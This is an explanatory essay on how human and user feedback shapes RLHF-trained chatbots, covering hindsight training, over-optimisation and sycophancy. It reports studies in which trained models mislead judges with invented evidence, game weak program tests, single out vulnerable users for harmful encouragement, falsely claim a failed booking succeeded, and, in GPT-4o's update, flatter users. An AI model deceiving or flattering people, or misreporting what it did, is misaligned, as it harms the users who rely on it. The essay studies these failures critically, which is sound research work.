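Ordinary training produced chatbots that pleased customers but sold them the wrong products. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The ordinary chatbot recommended a $1,010 set and said it was 8K, although the table didn't specify its resolution. The hindsight-trained chatbot correctly recommended a $1,438 set.

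Liang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training with 200 people recruited online, half of whom used an ordinary chatbot and half a hindsight-trained one. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

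| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | Hindsight-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the ordinary chatbot, that rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so the developer couldn't have used it to identify which customers had received bad advice. Learning one fact then lowered the average rating by more than a point, although the conversation was the same. That drop is a fairly direct measurement of the gap between expressed and informed preferences.

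However, the setting was artificial. Participants earned $1.10 for a task of about five minutes and bought nothing with their own money. They also gave the second rating shortly after the first, when they had just learned whether the purchase had gone well. Some may have changed their rating partly because a change seemed expected.

### Why an imperfect simulation can help

Hindsight training relies on simulated outcomes because developers can't let thousands of raters buy the wrong television, let alone take the wrong medicine. The simulator will sometimes be wrong, but the chatbot can't cause those errors by wording its answers persuasively.

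Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0 to her. If it lies, she buys one and expects a purchase worth 1, when its real worth is −1. Rated straight after the conversation, the lie wins. Now suppose a simulator tells her how the purchase turned out and is wrong 20% of the time. The lie is then worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

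on average, so honesty wins. The lie would break even only if the simulator were wrong half the time, and a more convincing lie would do no better. In the shopping task, the team replaced the large simulator with the small model that it was training. The small model predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility after training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Errors that consistently favour one kind of advice are more harmful. If the simulator wrongly treats every television of a certain brand as 8K, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand. In the shop, a table of features determines what is true, but nothing comparable exists for advice about careers or relationships, so raters would just replace their own mistaken predictions with the simulator's.

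Even a perfect simulator can mislead if each rater sees only one outcome. Suppose answer A recommends a quick laptop repair. Nine times out of ten the repair works, which is worth 2, but the tenth time it wipes the disk, which is worth −20. Answer B recommends backing up the disk first and is always worth 1. A rater who knew the odds would value A at −0.2 and pick it 23% of the time. Raters who see a single outcome pick A 73% of the time after a success and almost never after a wiped disk, so A wins about 66% of comparisons. The reward model would rank A higher because each comparison counts once, however much was at stake. Showing every rater all the outcomes and their frequencies would avoid this.

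### Missing facts and unexamined values

True utility in the shopping study depended on one known requirement and the price. The researchers told participants what to want, so the study measured how ratings change when people learn a missing fact. It couldn't show whether people would want something else after thinking it over. A real shopper might discover at home that she can't tell 8K from 4K and wish she had bought the cheaper set, but her purchase would count as a success under the study's measure. The study also didn't include anyone like Peter, the rater who knew the odds and still liked a definite answer. The results are therefore strong evidence about informed preferences in this setting but provide little evidence about reflective ones.

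What raters learn also limits what training can correct. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 model qualified and omitted a suitable one for $770. The dishwasher she bought had the racks she wanted, so the outcome gave her no reason to complain. Giving the simulated customer all the facts aligned satisfaction with true utility, but real raters would rarely have so much information.

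The training data also came from a language model standing in for customers. To check the model, the team had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of stores, and its choice matched the majority every time. If the true rate of agreement were 74%, the model would still match all ten about one time in 20. Agreement with the majority also provides no information about the people in the minority.

There is some evidence that the benefits extend beyond shopping, the only subject of the conversations the team used for training. On tests of whether a model makes things up, average accuracy was 44% for the original Llama-3-8B, 43% after ordinary training and 50% after hindsight training. Differences on a test of sycophancy were much smaller.

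### Asking raters to think about the long term

A cheaper option is to ask raters to imagine the outcome. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. Each request had four replies, two written by Reddit users and one each by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers recruited 161 teachers, counsellors, personnel staff and others whose work involves giving advice, and assigned each of them two requests. Raters first ranked the replies to each request from best to worst overall. They then imagined the person following each reply consistently for a few months, and ranked the replies by long-term benefit.

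GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well in the overall ranking. GPT-4o placed higher in the long-term ranking, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it gives little support to the team's conclusion that raters preferred GPT-4o for the long term. Both chatbots beat the Reddit replies in the overall ranking, and by a wider margin in the long-term one.

A follow-up with 49 raters hints at a larger effect. All the replies were edited versions of the earlier ones. A Reddit comment improved by an AI system ranked highest overall, while a GPT-4o reply improved the same way ranked highest on long-term benefit. The same people ranked the same texts, so the question may well have changed what they looked for, but the team reports no statistical test of the change in ranking.

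Kumar and colleagues measured only perceived benefit. Nobody followed the advice, and raters learned nothing new between the two rankings. A rater who overestimates how long people can keep up a strict morning routine will overrate that advice under either question. Asking about the long term might remind a rater of something she cares about and so bring her judgement closer to her reflective preference, but it doesn't give her the facts that an informed preference requires.

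### What raters believe about the AI system

When an AI system acts over many steps, raters also have to predict what the system will do next. Suppose a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a clumsy one will eventually go over the edge. A rater who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the short road, and training will then teach a clumsy car to take it.

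*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* puts such expectations into a formula, the *belief-based preference model*. Leaving out discounting, the probability that a rater picks clip 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(A(clip 1) − A(clip 2))))

where α measures how reliably she picks the clip she thinks is better. To get A(clip), she judges each action against what she thinks the agent would achieve on average from the same position, and adds up the differences. Both sides of that comparison depend on how she expects the agent to behave afterwards. If she expects perfect behaviour, the formula becomes the regret model described earlier.

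According to this account, raters should hold whichever beliefs lead to the best trained agent, and for a limited agent these may differ from a belief in perfect behaviour. A theorem bounds the cost of being wrong. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

The agent loses at most δ each time it repeats the mistake, so its total discounted loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and δ is 1, that total is at most 10. The theorem assumes that raters compare single actions and always pick the one they think is better, and that the trained agent follows every preference exactly.

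When a rater makes errors in several places, the researchers use the largest one as δ. This works if she misjudges only one action in each situation. But if she underrates the better of two actions by 1 and overrates the worse one by 1, she may choose the worse one even when it is almost 2 worse.

The team tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent that crosses a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and the raters had either a correct or a mistaken belief about that fraction. Correct beliefs usually led to better results. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average reward of 7.92 if the raters knew this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 if they thought it sometimes did. When it moved at random half the time, it earned −7.36 with correct beliefs and between −8.18 and −10.91 with wrong ones. But with 10% random moves, raters who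 wrongly assumed perfect control produced a better agent (3.11) than raters with the correct belief (1.47).

To find out whether real people's beliefs matter, the team showed some participants a video before they compared clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All three groups compared the same kinds of clips, in which the driving was always legal but was faster in one clip and more cautious in the other.

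People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015, 46 people per group). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen the safe drive about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

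The team analysed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and 113 of the original 259 participants failed its quality checks, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain. Seeing a crash might also make people think about safety in general without changing what they believe about this car. Participants who saw the crash described the car as less safe, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out this alternative.

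The researchers suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour during training. This would matter more for agents that install software or book travel than for a chatbot whose work ends when it has answered, since the chatbot has no later actions to predict.

### Teaching raters how to choose

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried to get people to choose in the way a given formula predicts, whereas most researchers look for a formula that fits the choices people already make. The researchers taught every participant the rewards in the delivery-van game described earlier. They then tried to move participants towards judging clips by partial return (the rewards earned during the clip) or by regret (how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones).

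The team tried three methods. The first showed raters each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip. The second trained raters to calculate one of these quantities and use it, with feedback on practice clips. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

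| Method | Target | People (treated / control) | Did choices move towards the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
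| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | A little (p < 0.05) |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | A little, not significantly |

Displaying the quantities is a proof of concept, since nobody knows real raters' reward functions in advance, but developers could use the other two methods. The researchers think people who trained on regret failed to apply it in a new game because the calculation tired them out, and those participants did find it harder to concentrate. The trained participants also had less room to change, because people without training already chose largely in line with regret.

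Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the team asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge a clip by how much it had improved the van's prospects, including through luck. Instead, the group's choices moved significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck.

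The p-values make these results look firmer than they are. In the training and question experiments, the tests treated each group's roughly 450 to 500 choices as separate observations, although only nine or ten people had made them. The team also removed and replaced participants who failed checks of attention and understanding. In the first training experiment, it removed nine of 19 people from the control group and nine of 19 from the partial return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Removing people so unevenly can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

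In most of the experiments, the treated groups' choices also produced reward functions that led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's did. An exception was training people to use partial return and testing them in the same game. They followed the rule closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices did worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to partial return leaving out information the developer needs, as the section on theory described.

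### Uncovering a preference or installing one

The researchers say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. This is easy to check in the van game because the team had taught participants the rewards. A developer working with real raters has no known rewards to check their choices against. If training changes the raters' choices, it may have helped them express what they already wanted or given them a new rule to follow.

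The size of the change can't show which of these happened. Training moved people towards partial return as readily as towards regret, and the two rules rank many pairs of clips differently. For those pairs, at most one rule can match what participants preferred before the training.

Participants' own opinions are more informative. The team asked them how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Since untrained people already leaned towards regret, the regret training probably sharpened a way of judging they already had. The partial return training seems instead to have taught people a new rule, which they applied despite agreeing with it only some of the time. But agreement after a lesson is weak evidence, because the lesson may have produced it.

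Telling a shopper that her new television lacks 8K resolution is easier to defend, because the statement is true and bears on a requirement she already has. If a developer tells raters only true things and they choose differently as a result, there is good reason to consider the new choice better informed.

Even true information can mislead raters if the developer shows them an unrepresentative part of it. A rater who sees only a car's best minute, or only its worst, will misjudge the car. The driving study showed that videos can change people's choices. It didn't show that either group ended up with more accurate beliefs, because the videos weren't a fair sample of how a particular car drives. A developer who wants informed preferences would need to show raters a representative sample, including typical failures.

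Installing a rule is acceptable when raters have Coyne's extension role, but it defeats the purpose when the company wants independent evidence of what people prefer.

Raters may also adopt rules that nobody gave them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it how they thought it should behave. Such a choice might express a considered view about how AI systems ought to behave, but it would be a mistake to read it as what the person wants for herself.

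### Critiques and extra time

A developer can also have an AI system point out flaws in each answer before the rater chooses. Saunders and colleagues studied this method, known as *critique assistance*, in 2022. Another option is to give raters more time. The two methods would help with different problems. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds could spend an extra ten minutes rereading an answer that says so and still pick it, unless she looked the claim up. A critique explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses would give her the missing fact.

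A rater who can't check a critique has to take the critic's word for it, so a well-written false critique might mislead her. An experiment on critiques should give some raters accurate critiques and others false ones of the same length and confidence. If both kinds change raters' choices equally often, the raters are deferring to the critic, and their choices don't show their informed preferences. A third group should get the extra reading time but no critique, because people who read a critique also spend longer on the answers.

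The experiment also needs to measure whether choices improve, because critiques, like the discussions among OpenAI's summarisation researchers, can increase agreement without making anyone better informed.

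## Experiments that train models on judges who cannot check the answer

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured how people judge existing answers. In training, the developer uses those judgements to change which answers the chatbot gives. If raters approve of some kind of bad answer, training makes it more common. A mistake that raters seldom had occasion to make can then affect a large share of conversations.

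### How a small gap grows

Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers to some question are true. Their value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and raters judge them perfectly. The other 1% are confident falsehoods with a value of −3, but raters who don't know the facts prefer them to any true answer. Only about 2% of random pairs compare a falsehood with a true answer, so a reward model that copied these raters exactly would agree with fully informed raters on about 98% of pairs.

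Now let the chatbot write several answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest, a method called *best-of-n sampling*.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a falsehood wins | Average real worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.1 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.2 |
| 256 | 92% | −2.6 |

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a small set mostly yields better true answers, but with enough answers to choose from, it nearly always yields a falsehood. The winner's score rises throughout, and the raters are no more mistaken in the last row than in the first. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a score past the point where it still tracks what the developer wanted.

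Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. The team trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain R followed the formula

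R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and then tested its predictions successfully with up to 60,000.

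The team attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may be better, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Simple random error in the smaller reward models can't explain the fall. If a score were real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the variance of quality, then 80% of any gain in the score would be a real gain in quality, however strongly the developer optimised for the score.

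In this experiment the stand-in for the raters was right by definition, so the curve reflects only the smaller models' errors in predicting the stand-in's choices. Gao and colleagues name a second source of over-optimisation that their set-up leaves out, the mismatch between what people choose and what they intend. For instance, raters may pick an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

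The known remedies address the first source. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data help. Combining several reward models also helps, and developers can collect fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes. But if the raters share a false belief, every reward model in the group will probably learn it, and fresh comparisons from the same raters will repeat it.

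More data also brings quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a reward model with 70 billion parameters stand in for the raters, and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They proved, for a simplified setting, that the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of real worth among answers, K is how far the chatbot may move from its original answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons can tell the developer about at most 2M answers, and the best of m normally distributed answers lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

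In the experiments, the highest gain grew roughly with √log M, though growth with log M fitted almost as well in several cases. √log M rises by only 40% as the number of comparisons, M, increases from 600 to 300,000. The team hasn't tested the result on human choices. In any case, the result concerns how well a developer can satisfy the preferences behind the labels. In the example with the falsehoods, a reward model that perfectly reproduced an unlimited number of choices would still score the falsehoods highest.

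### Arguments and programs that fool their judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the second source with human judges. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could tell when the judges were wrong.

In the first task, a chatbot based on the language model Llama-2-7B had to pick one of two possible answers to a question about a long story and argue for it. The team trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments. The other, more general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

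In the second task, a model wrote Python programs. The team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a couple of simple tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

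After training, 35 experienced readers judged the arguments. They had the story and three minutes for each argument. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Reward used in training | Approval of all answers | Wrong verdicts | Approval of wrong answers |
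|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct than before. The paper's headline figures, 24.1% and 18.3%, are the percentage-point increases in approval of wrong answers in the first and last rows. The judges were trying to find the right answer and earned money when they did, so they would presumably have reversed each false approval if they had known more.

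The trained chatbot invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the untrained version sometimes switched to defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it, but only 27% of the benchmark's. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

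Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded the model only for correct answers. Correctness went up, and false approvals rose much less than with the flawed reward, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### The missing stories

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its set-up as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

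The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, the code cut the text to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still gave the chatbot enough information to answer the question, and in 86–88% of cases it classified them as insufficient. When the team repeated the original training, the resulting chatbots picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

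The reward models had even less information. They saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so they could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the chatbot's inputs, even though the chatbot saw the story's opening. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

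Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the chatbot and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the chatbot reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (guessing would score 50%). In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

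To separate the causes, the team kept the new model and prompts but hid the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so showing the full story had let the chatbot learn to answer correctly. But the team defined *reward hacking* (in general, raising the score without doing what the developer wanted) as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. The hacking stopped even though the information was still missing, so the older model or the prompts must have played some part, contrary to the researchers' statement that the missing information entirely explains it. The test also doesn't rule out that the arguments became more persuasive, because people may approve more wrong answers even when accuracy stays flat.

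Only human judges could settle that, and Chandna's team didn't repeat the human study. The team also didn't rerun the version that produced the 24.1-point rise, which used a task-specific reward model. It argues that this version has the same defect, which seems right, since that reward model wasn't given the stories either.

The researchers examined the programming task without retraining the model. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable programs. Still, the researchers would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on this task.

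### Was the missing information a flaw?

The original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately. Raters who are short of time can't read a long article to check every answer, so a reward model without the article is in a similar position. The team added that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short.

This is a fair defence of using a judge who checks badly. It is a much weaker defence of hiding the story from the chatbot, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a judge who doesn't check approves 70% of plain arguments and 90% of arguments with invented evidence. When she does check, she approves right answers and rejects wrong ones. If she checks a share c of the time, a chatbot that knows the right answer wins approval at a rate of

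0.7(1 − c) + c

by arguing for it plainly, and 0.9(1 − c) by inventing a case for the wrong one. Honesty pays as soon as she checks more than one answer in six.

A chatbot that has to guess is right half the time, whether or not it invents evidence. If a judge checks a share c of its answers, its approval rate is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.5c without invented evidence and 0.9(1 − c) + 0.5c with it, so inventing evidence raises its approval rate unless she checks every answer. The original code cut the stories, which mostly removed the chance to gain approval by being right. It also hid them from the reward model, which set c to zero. The human judges were better able to check answers than the reward model because they could read the story for three minutes.

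Those judges' verdicts still show that when training rewards persuasion and does little to reward accuracy, real people approve more wrong answers, even when they earn more for catching them. For question-answering, the verdicts don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The repaired version suggests that a reward model with access to the facts can steer training towards correct answers.

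The programming result is stronger evidence, because the model could read most of the problems in full and some of the reward came from getting programs right. But two simple tests are a crude substitute for a reward model fitted to people's choices. Real raters fall between a judge with no access to the facts and one who always checks, because they can look things up but often don't, like the Anthropic raters in 2022 who preferred replies with links that didn't work.

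### Agreeing with the user

A judge who can't check an answer may judge it by whether it matches what she already thinks. Training a model on such judgements would encourage sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive. Other things being equal, truthfulness also earned a higher score. (They tested human judges too, but for that test they told the chatbot to deceive people, as Wen and colleagues point out, so it says little about what ordinary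 training produces.)

The finding is correlational, and users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the question in Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

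A small average difference could be harmless or serious, depending on which questions it comes from. Suppose agreement with the user adds 0.2 to an answer's score. Raters would pick the agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, and training with the weak penalty from the first section (β at 0.1) would multiply its odds by about 7. If the user is wrong and truth adds 0.5, however, the true answer leads by 0.3, and the same training multiplies its odds by about 20. Training amplifies whichever preference is stronger, so a modest preference for agreement does little damage where raters can recognise the truth but a lot where they can't.

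The worst case is a rater who shares the user's mistake, because being correct then does not raise an answer's score. This must have been common in Anthropic's 2022 data, since the raters wrote the users' messages themselves and so would have shared the beliefs in them.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a language model is trained to win users' approval. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations rated best and worst.

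| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the trained chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem such as drug use | Support for what she already wants to do | Encouraged it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | Claimed success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Left out the dangers |
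| Asking a political question | Agreement | Agreed, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, but the researchers had built the simulated users to reward them, which makes the result less alarming. They acknowledge, for example, that it is unrealistic for everyone who tries something harmful to enjoy it.

More surprisingly, in the conversations about personal problems, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. An example with invented numbers shows why so few users are enough. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time. A chatbot that treated everyone alike would give honest advice and win 79.2% approval.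 One that could tell the two groups apart would encourage only the vulnerable users and win 80.2%, which a developer tracking average satisfaction would see as a one-point gain.

The chatbot needs a clue to tell vulnerable users from others, and this experiment gave it a strong one. The researchers had an AI system write background details implying that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Real users are harder to tell apart, although their earlier conversations may reveal a good deal.

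Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using AI judges to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some situations and backfired in others, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

### From users to hired raters

Micah Carroll worked on both the simulated-user study and the re-examination of the missing stories. In the re-examination, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led released products to mislead people (the next section describes one case, an update to GPT-4o), but they call raters' feedback "importantly different".

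Users and raters differ partly in what they want from an answer. A user who is tempted to start smoking again may reward a chatbot for telling her to go ahead. A rater reading the same conversation has no craving to satisfy, and her instructions may tell her to prioritize avoiding harm. Clues about the user's character also don't help the chatbot win a rater's approval, because it can't use them to tell who the rater will be. The feedback format matters too, since users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply, whereas a rater comparing two replies may see honest advice beside the flattering one.

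Other weaknesses come from missing information, and these should apply to raters much more readily. In the booking task, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. A rater who reads only the conversation can't see it either, which is the hidden-events problem from the section on theory. The judges who approved false arguments about stories had nothing personal at stake, and training the model still made them easier to fool.

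A developer can fix the booking problem for raters by showing them the record of what the tool did, so that they can reject a false confirmation. A user normally has no such record when she reads that her flight is booked and presses the button. She may not find out that the confirmation was false until she reaches the airport.

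## Evidence from deployed chatbots and their users

Companies can collect a great deal of feedback from chatbot users, although users often rate answers before they know the results of relying on them. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it occasionally shows people two replies to choose between.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody controls the quality of their judgements. A company can check a rater's work by adding test questions or giving her the same pair of replies twice, but it can't do this with users, who choose their own questions and may click on either reply without reading both.

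### Separating careful users from careless ones

Cai and Li suggest having two different models write the two replies. If one model is better, careful users should choose it more often than not, while careless users will choose each about half the time. In their formula, the probability that a user picks the better model's reply is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often fully attentive people pick it, and η is the user's own attentiveness, from 0 for someone tossing a coin to 1 for someone who always takes care. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the better model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. The developer estimates η from each user's past choices and trains only on the choices of attentive users. In the researchers' experiments, this filtering improved the training.

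A 60% record would also fit an η of 1 with a μ of 0.6, or an η of 0.2 with a μ of 1, so the developer has to learn μ from another source. Cai and Li propose asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen pairs, but the filter then favours users who agree with the experts. Someone who reads carefully but has different tastes, and so picks the "worse" model 60% of the time, gets the lowest possible η and drops out of the data. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the topic into account where win rates differ. That could keep some of these users in the data, but a careful reader who lacks the relevant knowledge can still choose the false answer about antibiotics.

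### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of users' approval misleading a developer. OpenAI described what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

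OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also gave the model newer data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

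An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.6 lower on the thumbs signal. If the main signal is weighted 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.2 overall. With equal weights it trails by 0.1, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed. Training with the weak penalty from the first section (β = 0.1) would multiply the odds of the honest reply by about 7 in the first case, and the odds of the flattering reply by about 3 in the second.

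Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

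OpenAI's A/B test is probably decent causal evidence that the update pleased the people who tried it, since such tests normally assign people to versions at random, but the company published no figures. The evidence that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy is weaker, because OpenAI made several changes at once and hasn't reported retraining the model without that signal. It says only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift.

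It is also unclear whether anyone's informed preference differed from their first reaction. Users liked the update in the test, but feedback after the release helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it. The people who complained may not have been the ones who had liked it. To show that users changed their minds, OpenAI would have needed ratings from the same people before and after they noticed the flattery.

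The case can't show that hired raters reward flattery, because the new signal came from users and OpenAI doesn't say whether the main signal came from raters, AI judges or both. If raters' choices made up much of the main signal, they had helped keep sycophancy down.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help only if people are better judges after months of use than they are just after reading a reply.

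### What wins votes on a leaderboard

Users' choices also determine public rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between two chatbots and learn their names only after voting. The site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and developers advertise high ranks.

In August 2024 the site's organisers published a version of the ranking that adjusts for style. They added a term to the usual formula:

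P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + c·z)))

Here s is a chatbot's score, z is the difference between the two answers in length or formatting, and c is how strongly that difference sways voters. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a gap of 0.41. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length accounts for 0.30 of the gap, A would win only about 53% of votes between answers of equal length. The organisers found that length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. With the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the ranking, while two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, moved down. The organisers made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025.

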